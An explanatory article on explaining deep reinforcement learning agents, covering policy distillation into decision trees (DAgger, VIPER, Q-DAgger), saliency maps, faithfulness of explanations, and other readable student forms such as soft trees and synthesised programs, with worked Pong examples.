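# Policy distillation and saliency maps as explanations of deep reinforcement learning agents

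## What does it mean to explain a deep reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent chooses its actions with a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights, often more than a million of them, until the agent collects a lot of reward, so nobody writes the network's rules. A person who reads those weights learns nothing useful about why the agent moves left rather than right.

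Explainable reinforcement learning is research aimed at filling this gap. Two of its most common tools are policy distillation, which trains a readable model to imitate the network, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the network's output. Understanding either one requires some vocabulary, and Atari's table-tennis game Pong is a good example for introducing it.

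### Pong as a learning problem

In the Farama Foundation's *Pong*, which researchers commonly use, the agent moves the right-hand paddle and the computer moves the left. At each step the agent receives a 210 by 160 pixel colour image and picks one of six actions. It gains a point when the ball gets past the opponent and loses one when the ball gets past its own paddle.

The *state* is the information on which the agent acts. One frame of Pong is not quite enough, because it does not show which way the ball is moving. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) shrank the last four frames to 84 by 84 grey pixels each and stacked them. The *reward* is the change in score, which is +1 when the agent wins a point, −1 when its opponent does, and 0 at nearly all other steps. A *policy*, written π, maps a state to an action or to probabilities over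 actions.

The agent does not try to maximise the next reward. It tries to maximise the *return*, which is the total of all rewards still to come, usually with later ones counted for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a point the agent wins 60 steps from now adds 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55, to the present return.

*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) defines three quantities in terms of the return. The *state value* V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much more or less return the agent can expect from taking action a first than from following its policy throughout.

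Suppose the ball is approaching the upper right corner, and the action values are 0.60 for moving up, 0.20 for staying put and −0.50 for moving down. For an agent that always takes the best action, the state value is 0.60 and the three advantages are 0, −0.40 and −1.10. Just after the agent has hit the ball back, all three action values might be near 0.50 and all the advantages near 0, because the paddle's next move will hardly affect the rally. Wang and colleagues make the same point with the driving game Enduro, where steering left or right matters only when a collision is close. An explanation of a decision should reflect how much the choice of action matters, and some decisions barely need explaining.

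Networks differ in which of these quantities they output. The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues takes in the stacked frames and returns one estimated action value per action, which makes six for Pong. The policy is implicit in these estimates, since the agent takes the action with the highest value. An actor-critic network has two kinds of output. The Pong agent in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) has seven output units. Six produce *logits*, raw scores that the softmax function converts into action probabilities (the actor), and the seventh estimates the state value (the critic). In both designs, the outputs rank or weight the actions without giving reasons for the ranking.

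### A readable copy, or a marked-up picture

Distillation addresses the unreadable network by training a second policy to imitate it. In the simplest version, the neural agent, called the *teacher*, plays the game while a program records the states it meets and the actions it picks. The program then fits a *student* to those records. The student can be a decision tree, which chooses an action through a chain of threshold tests, such as whether the ball is more than a certain distance above the paddle. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) produced some 40,000 students using methods of this family, which also includes VIPER, a well-known algorithm for extracting trees. For the Atari games, where a test on the brightness of a single pixel would mean little to a reader, they gave the students an object-centric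 state, which lists objects and their positions instead of pixels. For Pong, that list has 20 entries.

A saliency map shows how strongly each region of an input image affects a chosen output of the network in a given state. It covers one decision at a time and leaves the network unchanged. Perturbation methods make the map by blurring a small patch of the image, running the network again, recording how much the output changes, and repeating this across the image. In Pong, for example, blurring the ball makes its position uncertain. If the logits change a lot, that patch of the map is bright. Other methods compute gradients or use the network's attention weights.

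The literature calls the first kind of explanation *global*, because it covers the agent's behaviour in every state, and the second kind *local*, because it covers one decision and the next frame needs a new map. A second division, which *TREX* (2026) lays out, separates agents that are interpretable by construction from agents that are explained afterwards. This division causes some confusion with distillation, because the finished tree is readable by construction, and the path from its root to an action is a good local explanation of what the tree does. As an account of the network, though, the tree is an after-the-fact approximation, as the saliency map is. *STACHE* (2025) notes in passing that the distilled copies have gaps in fidelity and that the maps can be unreliable.

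Policy distillation and saliency maps are both popular. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2025) counted 34 works that build a readable substitute for an opaque policy, half of them with decision trees, and 32 that produce saliency maps.

### From smaller networks to readable ones

The term "policy distillation" predates this use. Training a small model on the outputs of a large one dates to 2006 work on supervised learning, and the name "distillation" dates to 2014. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2015), from Google DeepMind, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. A trained DQN played Atari games, a buffer stored the frames with the DQN's action values, and a second neural network learned from the buffer.

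"Policy Distillation" compares three targets for training a student network to copy a teacher: the teacher's action values, its top action alone, and the probabilities obtained by dividing the action values by a "temperature" of 0.01 and applying softmax. On the game Breakout, students of the same size as the teacher reached 34%, 78% and 95% of its score respectively. Training on the action values works badly because the choice of action often depends on a very small difference between two values, and a squared-error loss barely penalizes the student for getting that difference wrong. The low temperature magnifies the difference, so that a gap of 0.02 between two action values becomes a ratio of about 7 to 1 between their probabilities. A student can therefore have a small average error on the teacher's action values and still play much worse.

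With the third target, a student with 113,346 parameters, about a fifteenth of the DQN's 1,693,362, matched its teachers on average over ten games, and one with 61,954 kept 84% of their performance. Rusu and colleagues list three purposes for the method: smaller models, one network that plays several games, and more stable training. They do not list readability, and a network with 113,346 parameters is about as hard for a person to understand as one with 1.7 million.

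Later researchers kept the procedure but changed the type of student model. For example, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, cite the 2015 paper for the method but give a different reason for using it, which is that operators rarely deploy controllers they cannot inspect. Their teacher is an actor-critic network that decides when an offshore wind farm should depart from its promised output to help balance the Belgian grid. Their student is an explainable boosting machine, a sum of curves and small heat maps, one for each input or pair of inputs, which an engineer can examine one by one. In simulations built on real grid and turbine data, the teacher cut the farm's imbalance costs by 93% and the student by 82%, compared with 54% for a price-threshold rule of the kind industry often uses.

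The standard of success has also changed. In 2015, a student that lost a tenth of its teacher's score was a slightly disappointing result for compression, but the same loss is acceptable in the wind farm if it produces a controller that someone may be willing to switch on.

### Faithful, plausible, easy to follow

People praise an explanation for at least three different things, and the praise tends to blur together.

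*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the network computes, and *plausibility* is how convincing a person finds it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for keeping the two apart. They wrote about language processing, but their argument applies equally to reinforcement learning agents. They imagine a judge who relies on a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and on a plausible explanation that does not reflect how the program reached it. The judge is worse off the more convincing that explanation is.

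Users can perform better with an explanation even if it is unfaithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a deliberately silly system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, though every highlight would misrepresent the system's reasoning. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need it. Such judgements are tempting in Pong. Anyone who has played the game expects a good player to watch the ball, so a map with a bright ball looks correct and a map with a dark ball looks broken, before anyone has tested either against the network.

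An obvious way to evaluate a distilled student is to measure its *agreement* with the teacher, the share of tested states in which both choose the same action. Many papers call this fidelity. Low agreement is evidence that the student explains the teacher poorly. High agreement is only limited evidence that it explains the teacher well, because it supports a claim about reasoning only on the assumption that models that act alike also reason alike. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption in the literature without endorsing it. Suppose the opponent's paddle in Pong always follows the ball. A teacher that steers by the opponent's paddle and a student that steers by the ball would then agree in almost every state, but the student's rules about the ball would misdescribe how the teacher chooses its actions. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that no simplified account can be perfectly faithful,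 and they call for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no, which seems right for both policy distillation and saliency maps.

The third quality, *simulatability*, concerns how much effort it takes to follow a model by hand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model transparent in this sense if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. For trees, he distinguishes the effort of computing one output from the size of the whole model. A balanced tree with 128 leaves needs only seven tests to reach an action, but a reader who wants to know the whole policy must read 127. A deep enough tree can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. To measure both aspects, Kohler and colleagues rewrote every policy as plain step-by-step code, then recorded its size in bytes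 and the time it took to compute one action. Trees computed actions faster than neural networks, but the networks were sometimes smaller.

Simulatability is a property of the student, and we can't learn anything about the teacher from it. A four-leaf decision tree is easy to follow whether or not it resembles the teacher network at all. Nobody can simulate a saliency map, because it doesn't compute an action. The nearest equivalent is to ask people to predict the agent's action from the image and the map.

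The wind farm example shows that these qualities can conflict. Bruninx and colleagues' first student raised the farm's output further when it had already produced more than promised in the current quarter-hour. Sometimes that surplus came only from a bad forecast, and a market expert could not have justified raising output then. Bruninx and colleagues replaced the term that caused this behaviour. The student became easier to justify, but its fit to the teacher dropped (R², the share of variation explained, went from 0.61 to 0.57), and its cost saving fell from about 89% to 80% before a further change to the training brought it to 82%. This trade is reasonable if the student will replace the teacher as the controller, but it is a bad one if the goal is to learn what the teacher does, since the teacher may well have had the same habit and the edited student would not show it.

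### Why a run of decisions is harder to explain than a label

Saliency maps came to reinforcement learning from image classification, where a network labels each picture separately. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) point out that an agent's choices, by contrast, interact over long stretches of time, and that researchers use the maps to make claims about behaviour across many frames.

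An agent's action changes its next input, which is a particular problem for distillation. Suppose a student agrees with its teacher in 99% of states, and a rally in Pong takes 100 decisions. If the disagreements are independent, the student gets through the rally without one only about 37% of the time. When an image classifier with the same error rate mislabels a picture, the next picture is unaffected. But a disagreement in Pong may leave the student's paddle somewhere the teacher would never have put it, in a state the training data does not cover. Rusu and colleagues had their teacher take 5% of its actions at random while it generated the training data, so that the data covered more of the game. Many disagreements are harmless and a few lose the point, so counting them is a poor way to measure the damage.

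Rewards can also arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned them, as Mnih and colleagues note. In Pong, a paddle movement earns nothing when the agent makes it and is justified, if at all, by a point scored some seconds later. A saliency map shows how the current image influences the current output, but not the future reward that made the action worth learning. It can also miss the influence of the past. The Pong agent studied by Greydanus and colleagues carries a memory from frame to frame, but they compute their maps by blurring only the latest frame, which leaves intact whatever the agent remembers about the ball's earlier path.

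Researchers have mostly worked around this difficulty. Saulières sorted the literature by what each method explains and found 176 works on whole policies, 90 on single actions and 13 on sequences of actions.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most saliency experiments on agents use Atari games, according to Saulières. Studies of distilled policies add small control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or landing a simulated spacecraft, and simulated robots with a few joints. These test beds are easy to run and repeat, and in a game like Pong a researcher can change the situation and watch what the agent does. Even the wind farm controller has run only in simulation. Of the 238 works that Saulières places squarely in the field, only 55 include a user study.

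The leading agents in 2026 are language models, which developers train partly with reinforcement learning. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, covers reasoning models alongside game-playing networks. The experiments on readable copies and saliency maps, however, concern an older and much smaller kind of agent, which takes an image or a short list of numbers as input and controls a few buttons or motors. Their results do not automatically apply to an agent that reads and writes text.

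## How is a neural policy copied into a decision tree?

In *behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of distillation, the student learns only from records of the teacher's own play. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) still uses this method. It collects 100,000 records from 1,000 episodes, and each record describes the state with 50 numbers. Each agent's tree has about 1,800 tests when limited to 15 levels and about 4,200 when limited to 20.

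The usual algorithm for growing the tree dates from 1984. Most research on copying policies is about which states the records should cover and how much weight each record should get.

### How a tree grows

The algorithm is CART, short for "classification and regression trees". It starts with all the records in one group and tries every feature with every useful threshold, for example "the ball is higher than 40 pixels". It then splits the group using the test that leaves the least mixture of actions within the two resulting groups. It repeats this search inside each new group until the tree reaches a limit on depth or number of leaves. Each final group becomes a leaf, which outputs the group's most common action.

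A common measure of uniformity is Gini impurity, which Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, write as

G = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

where pₖ is the share of the group's records that have action k. Suppose 100 records from Pong contain 50 ups and 50 downs, so that G = 0.5. A test of whether the ball is above the paddle puts 45 ups and 5 downs in one group, and 5 ups and 45 downs in the other. Each group has G = 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18, so the test lowers the impurity by 0.32. CART chooses the test with the largest drop.

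If tests were chosen by how many errors they remove, many would look equally useless, as Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*. Suppose there are 80 records of staying put and 20 of moving up, and a test sends 50 of the "stay" records to one side and everything else to the other. "Stay" is still the most common action on both sides, so there are 20 errors both before and after the test. But the test has gathered all the "up" records into one half, where a later test can isolate them, and Gini impurity reflects this by falling from 0.32 to 0.24.

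CART is greedy, meaning that it never reconsiders an earlier test. This is a problem when two tests are useful only together. Suppose the right action is "left" when two features are both high or both low, and "right" otherwise. Neither feature separates the actions by itself, so CART gains nothing by testing either one first. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) includes a problem of this type with 200 states. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1, three-level trees from a CART-based method scored 0.34, and the best possible three-level tree scored 1.00.

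### Why a cloned student drifts

A tree can match its records closely and still play badly, because one disagreement with the neural policy can lead to a state the records do not cover, as in the Pong rally. The tree's tests are little better than guesses there, so further mistakes are likely.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Suppose that an episode has T steps, that each step can cost at most 1, and that the clone disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the states the teacher visits. Call the teacher's expected return minus the student's the *shortfall*. Then

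shortfall ≤ T²ε

The bound has one factor of T because the student has T chances to make its first mistake, and another because that mistake can spoil every step that follows. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100, which is the largest possible loss over 100 steps, so it guarantees nothing.

In some problems, the number of mistakes really does grow at the rate the bound allows. Ross and colleagues cite one in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. It errs 1% of the time during training, when it is given the correct previous item. In use it has only its own previous prediction to work from, and their formula then gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps, compared with one if errors did not spread.

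### DAgger: let the student play and the teacher label

Ross and colleagues propose DAgger ("dataset aggregation") as a remedy. The first round is ordinary cloning. In every later round, the current student plays, and the program records what the teacher would have done in each state the student reached. It then adds these records to all the old ones and fits a new student to the whole collection. If the student tends to drift into unusual states, the next batch of records includes the actions the teacher would take to recover from them.

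This requires a teacher that can label any state on demand, which is inconvenient for a human driver but takes little computation for a neural network.

DAgger's guarantee, after enough rounds, is

shortfall ≤ uTε + a constant

This bound differs from the cloning bound in two ways. First, ε is now the error rate of the best student that the chosen type of model allows, measured on the states that the successive students visited. If no tree of the permitted size can imitate the teacher, ε stays large however long the procedure runs. Second, u replaces one factor of T, where u is the largest shortfall that a single wrong action can cause if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. In a game where the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the total shortfall grows only in proportion to T. But if one wrong move can end the game, u may be as large as T,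 and the guarantee is as weak as it was for cloning.

### A student that is nearly always "wrong" and nearly perfect

DAgger still counts all disagreements equally. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) constructs a small decision problem of adjustable length to show what is wrong with that. A version with 19 states is easy to follow.

The states form a row numbered from −9 on the left to 9 on the right. The agent starts at 0 and has 30 steps. It receives a reward of 29.5 for reaching state 9 and nothing for reaching state −9. It can also exit the row by moving down from state −8, which gives a reward of 30. The teacher therefore moves left to state −8 and then down.

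Suppose there are only two possible students. The first always moves left. It visits ten states and agrees with the teacher in nine of them, but it walks past the side exit and earns 0. The second always moves right. It also visits ten states and disagrees with the teacher in nine of them, but it earns 29.5. An algorithm that minimises disagreement will choose the first student.

Bastani and colleagues replace the count of disagreements with a loss based on the teacher's own values:

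loss(s) = V(s) − Q(s, student's action)

This is the negative of the advantage of the student's action. For the student that always moves left, the loss is 0 until state −8, where it is 30. For the student that always moves right, the loss is 0 in states 0 to 7, because the teacher could still take over, turn round and reach the side exit in time. In state 8, another step to the right has a loss of 0.5.

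The totals, 30 and 0.5, exactly equal the shortfalls of the two students. The appendix of *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) proves this in general. In the proof, the student takes over from the teacher one action at a time. If the student chooses only the first action, the expected return drops by the loss in the first state. If it also chooses the second, the return drops further by the loss in the second state. Once the student chooses every action, these drops add up to the whole gap in expected return between teacher and student.

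### From the loss to a weight

The difficulty is that this loss depends on which wrong action the student takes, whereas an ordinary tree-growing program only registers whether an action matches its label. Q-DAgger, the algorithm that Bastani and colleagues derive from DAgger, therefore assumes the worst. It multiplies each disagreement by a weight that depends on the state alone:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

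In the earlier Pong example, where the ball is approaching and the action values are 0.60, 0.20 and −0.50, the weight is 1.10. Just after the agent has hit the ball back, the weight is close to 0. A tree limited to a few tests will therefore use them on states where the ball is approaching. The weight is only a rough approximation of the loss. A student that stays put as the ball approaches loses 0.40, but Q-DAgger weights the mistake at 1.10.

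This crudeness matters even in the chain. Bastani and colleagues specify that trying an unavailable action, such as moving down from state 3, ends the episode with no reward. The lowest action value is therefore 0 in every state from −8 to 8, so these states all have a weight of 30, and the student that always moves left still scores better on the weighted count, as it did on the plain count. If the minimum covers only the available actions, the weight is 30 in state −8, 0.5 in state 8 and 0 in between, as the example requires. The published result about the two students is still correct because it concerns the loss, but it doesn't show that weighting would select the better one.

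With the weight in place, the guarantee becomes

shortfall ≤ Tε_w + a small term

where ε_w is the average *weighted* error. The factor u has disappeared from the formula, but only because the cost of mistakes is now inside ε_w. The gain comes when the student's mistakes fall in states where little is at stake. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, one fatal state makes u equal to 100, and the student disagrees with the teacher in 5% of states, all of them with a weight of 0.1. DAgger's bound is 100 × 100 × 0.05 = 500, which is useless. The weighted bound is 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5.

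*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) studied a key-and-door puzzle with 16,944 states, small enough to calculate everything exactly. The students were short lists of rules instead of trees. They disagreed with their fully trained teachers in about 5% of states, weighted by how often the teacher visits them. A bound on the difference in return that assumes every disagreement has the largest possible effect came to about 990, although the best achievable return is 0.81. Weighting each disagreement by its actual advantage gave a bound of 0.073. The true difference was also 0.073, with the students earning the higher return.

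### VIPER's loop

VIPER is Q-DAgger adapted to decision trees. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees about which software could prove safety properties, and readability was a lesser concern. The algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Run the current student for a set number of episodes and record the states it reaches. In the first round, run the teacher instead.
2. Label each of these states with the teacher's action.
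3. Add the new records to the pool from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a fresh training set from the pool, picking each record with a probability proportional to its weight w(s).
5. Fit a tree to this training set with CART.

At the end, VIPER tests all the trees and returns the one that performs best, because a later tree is not always better than an earlier one. The resampling in step 4 makes a state with ten times the weight appear about ten times as often in the training data, so CART needs no modification.

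The guarantee does not strictly carry over to VIPER, because it requires a loss function that is convex in the student's parameters (roughly, one with a single valley), and decision trees do not have one. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that VIPER is a heuristic version of the algorithm they analysed.

Many teachers do not output the action values needed to compute the weights. An agent trained with a policy-gradient method such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) outputs action probabilities and perhaps a state value. For such agents, VIPER replaces Q(s, a) with the logarithm of each action's probability, so the weight becomes the logarithm of the ratio of the highest action probability to the lowest. The weight is about 4.6 for probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and about 0.3 for probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

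The justification comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the best policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their values. For a teacher that fits this description, differences in log-probability are differences in value. For other teachers this is a questionable assumption, since a network can give one action a very high probability even when the choice hardly affects its return.

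### Tree sizes in 2018

The main test was Pong. The teacher was a DQN that played from images and won every game 21–0. The student instead received a symbolic state made up of the position and velocity of the ball and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk of its own paddle. VIPER ran for 80 rounds of 10 episodes. Bastani and colleagues then grew trees of various depths with VIPER and with unweighted DAgger, and recorded the smallest tree that reached each score.

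| Score in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

These counts include the leaves, so a tree with 769 nodes has 384 tests. A student that concedes one point in a match needs only 63 tests, so most of the larger tree serves to avoid losing that point. The symbolic description also leaves out the opponent's paddle, so a tree built from these features can't reveal anything the network may have learned about the opponent.

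On cart-pole, the pole-balancing task, a tree with just one test and two leaves got the maximum return of 200, which suggests that the task is too easy to distinguish good distillation methods from bad ones. At the other extreme, the tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, got a return of 4,014, against the network's 4,189, but its 9,757 nodes included nearly 5,000 tests, too many for anyone to read.

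Bastani and colleagues wrote that VIPER's Pong trees were smaller than the unweighted ones "likely because VIPER prioritizes accuracy on critical states", but they did not isolate the cause. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), one reviewer asked why the unweighted trees were larger, which problems have critical states, and whether the usual control benchmarks are among them. Later experiments bear on these questions.

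### Does the weighting help?

Unlike plain cloning, VIPER collects states by running the student and weights them. Li and colleagues tested a version that kept the weights but took all its data from the teacher's play. They compared it with plain cloning on cart-pole and two other small control tasks, using six tree sizes for each task. Cloning had the higher average return in 13 of the 18 comparisons and tied in two. On tasks like these, weighting alone doesn't seem to improve the tree's return and may lower it.

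On Pong, with trees of at most 80 nodes, VIPER scored −7.6 when trained without the student's states. Full VIPER did about as well as Li and colleagues' method, which scored 21.0. Like the restricted VIPER, that method learns only from the teacher's play, so running the student is not the only way to reduce drift. Li and colleagues instead change how the tree grows by giving CART the advantage of *every* action in a state, where VIPER attaches one weight to the whole state. The penalty for choosing a worse action then depends on how much worse it is.

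Their method also visited states much more like the teacher's. On a statistical measure of the distance between two sets of states, its states were 0.09 from the teacher's, compared with 0.34 for full VIPER. Li and colleagues blame the pooled data, because some of it comes from situations the teacher would never get into but still shapes the tree. This is harmless if someone only wants a good player, but anyone using the tree to learn how the network plays will find some rules that describe what the network would do in situations it never reaches.

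A more direct challenge to the weighting came from Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. They ran DAgger and Q-DAgger on the original Atari Pong, with object positions as the state, and found that trees of equal size played about equally well. They offer three possible reasons for the conflict with the 2018 result:

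- The weights may help only if the teacher's action values are accurate. Their Atari teachers were PPO agents, which have none, so log-probabilities would have to stand in.
- Their trees could test the difference between two features, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's. VIPER's trees could test only one feature at a time, and so needed many more tests to express the same comparison.
- They limited the number of leaves, whereas Bastani and colleagues limited the depth. A tree with a depth limit is free to fill up every branch, including branches that contribute almost nothing to the score.

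If the last reason is correct, the tenfold difference in size mostly reflects how the DAgger trees were grown, rather than how large they had to be. None of the three reasons has been tested separately. So far, the advantage of weighting on Pong has appeared in one set-up but not in another.

The 2025 study by Kohler and colleagues compared the methods on a larger scale, using about 40,000 distilled students. DAgger clearly beat cloning on both groups of tasks where they ran the two methods, classic control problems and simulated robots. The best method overall depended on the type of task, with DAgger performing best on the robots and Q-DAgger on the Atari games.

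That second finding is weaker than it sounds. Kohler and colleagues did not run Q-DAgger on the robots, because its weight requires a minimum over a finite list of actions and a robot's joints take continuous commands. They also did not run cloning on the Atari games. The Atari comparison uses only about 400 of the 40,000 students, and the averages mix trees with linear policies and small neural networks. The study strongly supports training a student on states it reaches itself, but its evidence for the weights is limited to the Atari games.

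### What a small tree can't copy

All of these methods assume that the student can do roughly what the teacher does, but a tree small enough to read often can't. Vos and Verwer studied this on 13 small problems where they could calculate the optimal policy and use it as the teacher. They limited trees to three levels, which allows seven tests. VIPER imitated the teacher, while their own method, OMDT, searched for the tree with the highest return without using the teacher. Given two hours, OMDT equalled or beat VIPER on 11 of the 13 problems.

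The clearest case was Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a slippery 12 by 12 grid without falling into holes. VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and OMDT's 0.68, on the scale where optimal play scores 1. The teacher often went through the right-hand side of the grid, so VIPER used some of its tree's few leaves to copy the teacher's moves there. But the tree was too simple to follow the teacher's route. It stayed on the left, where it had too few leaves remaining to avoid the holes, and more running time would not have helped.

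This is the chain problem in a more natural setting. The best simple policy may take a different route from the best complicated one, and a student that learns only from the teacher's labels has no way of finding it. But OMDT needs a complete mathematical description of the problem, and on noughts and crosses, with 2,424 states, it was still well behind VIPER after two hours. More importantly here, an OMDT tree has no connection to any network, so it can replace a neural policy but can't explain one.

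The alternative is to let the tree grow large and cut it back afterwards. Ringer and Tokic fitted trees of up to 1,024 leaves to states labelled by neural teachers. On most of their ten tasks, the trees came close to the teacher's return, but the tree scored 5,023 to the teacher's 8,898 on the half-cheetah task, and 1,815 to 3,917 on a walking-robot task. On one version of a spacecraft-landing task, the tree scored 233 and its teacher only 149. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the teacher was overfitted, but whatever the cause, the tree must have behaved differently from its teacher to score so much higher.

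The pruning method runs the tree, counts visits to each node, and removes the least-visited nodes in batches, restoring a batch if the return falls too far. This check is necessary because some rarely visited nodes are crucial, as one would expect in a task with critical states. On another version of the landing task, pruning reduced the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and the average return fell from 237 to 206. Scores varied by 90 points or more between episodes, so the exact loss is uncertain, but most of the original tree was unnecessary for playing well.

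The choice of features can matter far more than the choice of imitation method. Garrido-Merchán trained trees to imitate PPO teachers on a grid puzzle in which the agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. The VIPER trees used a margin between logits in place of VIPER's usual weight. When the features gave positions relative to the agent, plain CART trees had a median of 17 leaves and VIPER trees 14, and both matched the teacher's return of about 0.97. When the features were absolute grid coordinates, the medians rose to 359 leaves for CART and 387 for VIPER, and the returns fell to 0.61 and 0.51 respectively.

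## What other readable forms can a policy be copied into?

An ordinary decision tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed number, and each of its leaves gives one fixed action. Both restrictions make trees larger. In Pong, the decision to move up depends on the ball's height relative to the paddle. A tree that can only test the two heights separately has to approximate this comparison with a series of thresholds. To control a motor that accepts any force between −1 and 1, a tree needs a separate leaf for each force it is meant to produce. Other kinds of student relax these restrictions but are usually harder to read.

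### Soft decision trees

A soft decision tree replaces the yes-or-no test with a weighted sum. Each node multiplies every input by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability of taking the right-hand branch:

p(right) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the input, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to the range 0 to 1. Each leaf holds a probability for every action, and the tree averages these distributions over all leaves, weighting each leaf by the probability of reaching it. A small change in a weight changes the output only slightly, so the tree can learn by gradient descent, as a neural network does.

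When the input is an image, the weights at a node also form an image, called a filter. Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) distilled a network that played the Mario AI benchmark, a platform game, into soft trees of fixed depth. They inspected the filters to see which inputs led to which action probabilities, and called the results preliminary. Bruninx and colleagues consider such filters hard to explain to end users. They also tried soft trees on their wind farm, but left them out of the main experiments because the trees did not perform competitively.

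One remedy is to harden the tree after training, so that each node sends the input down its more probable branch. This can change the decision. Suppose a Pong tree has a single node, which gives the left leaf a probability of 0.6 and the right leaf 0.4. The left leaf gives "up" 0.55 and "stay" 0.45, and the right leaf gives "stay" 0.90 and "down" 0.10. The soft tree weights both leaves, which gives "stay" 0.63 and "up" 0.33, so it most likely stays. The hardened tree uses only the left leaf and moves up. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, report that hardening usually causes a significant drop in performance.

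Explicit rules avoid the problem because they don't need hardening. In *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues distil a policy into rules with an algorithm based on CN2, an established rule learner. They also use information from training to identify actions that are nearly as good as the best one. The student may pick any of these, so it has less need for extra rules to reproduce arbitrary choices.

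### Programs found by search

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, copied a neural racing driver into a short program. The car drives in TORCS, a racing simulator, where 29 sensors report its state and the policy sets the steering and acceleration. A person first writes a *sketch*, a grammar that fixes the program's general shape. The sketch for TORCS allows if-then-else branches that each end in a PID controller, a standard industrial formula for keeping a measurement near a target. A search then finds the conditions and the numbers.

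The search starts from a pool of programs that imitate the teacher and keeps the one that earns the most reward on the track. It then generates programs of similar structure, favoring shorter ones, tunes their numerical parameters, and picks the one whose actions are closest to the teacher's. After each round, the current program drives a lap and the teacher labels the situations it encountered, as in DAgger. The search stops when the reward no longer improves.

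One of the resulting programs controls acceleration. It uses two of the 29 sensors: the car's position across the track and the engine's revolutions per minute. If the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, the target for the engine reading is 0.44, and otherwise it is 0.40. The acceleration is then

3.97 × (target − reading) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five such gaps) + 48.79 × (previous reading − latest reading)

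With a target of 0.44 and a steady reading of 0.40, this comes to about 0.16, so the car speeds up gently. If the reading has just climbed from 0.39 to 0.40, the last term adds −0.49 and brings the total to about −0.33. So the program eases off when the engine is already speeding up, even though the reading is still below the target.

Without a teacher, the best program the search found took more than two minutes per lap on the easier track, and the search found none that could finish on the harder track within 12 hours. With the teacher, the program's laps took 62 seconds on the easier track and 159 on the harder one, while the network's took 54 and 110. Without the extra situations from the student's own driving, or without the sketch, the search found no program that could complete a lap on either track.

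The program was slower than the network it was copied from but more robust, and its steering varied less than a third as much. Verma and colleagues also ran both on four tracks that neither had trained on. The program finished all four, while the network crashed on every one. When they blocked the program's two crucial sensors half the time on the easier track, the program drove 1,976 metres before crashing and the network drove 21.

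These qualities make the program a good replacement for the network but a questionable explanation of it. The program finishes four races in which the network crashes, so it is following a different policy. Verma and colleagues attribute its smoother driving to the constraints in the sketch, which a person wrote. Because of that sketch, the program would have consisted of PID controllers whatever the network was computing.

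### Finite-state machines

The racing program can use a history of five readings. A recurrent network carries memory from step to step without that limit, and a tree whose only input is the current frame cannot represent this memory. A finite-state machine can represent part of it with a small number of memory states, an action for each, and a table giving the next state for every kind of observation.

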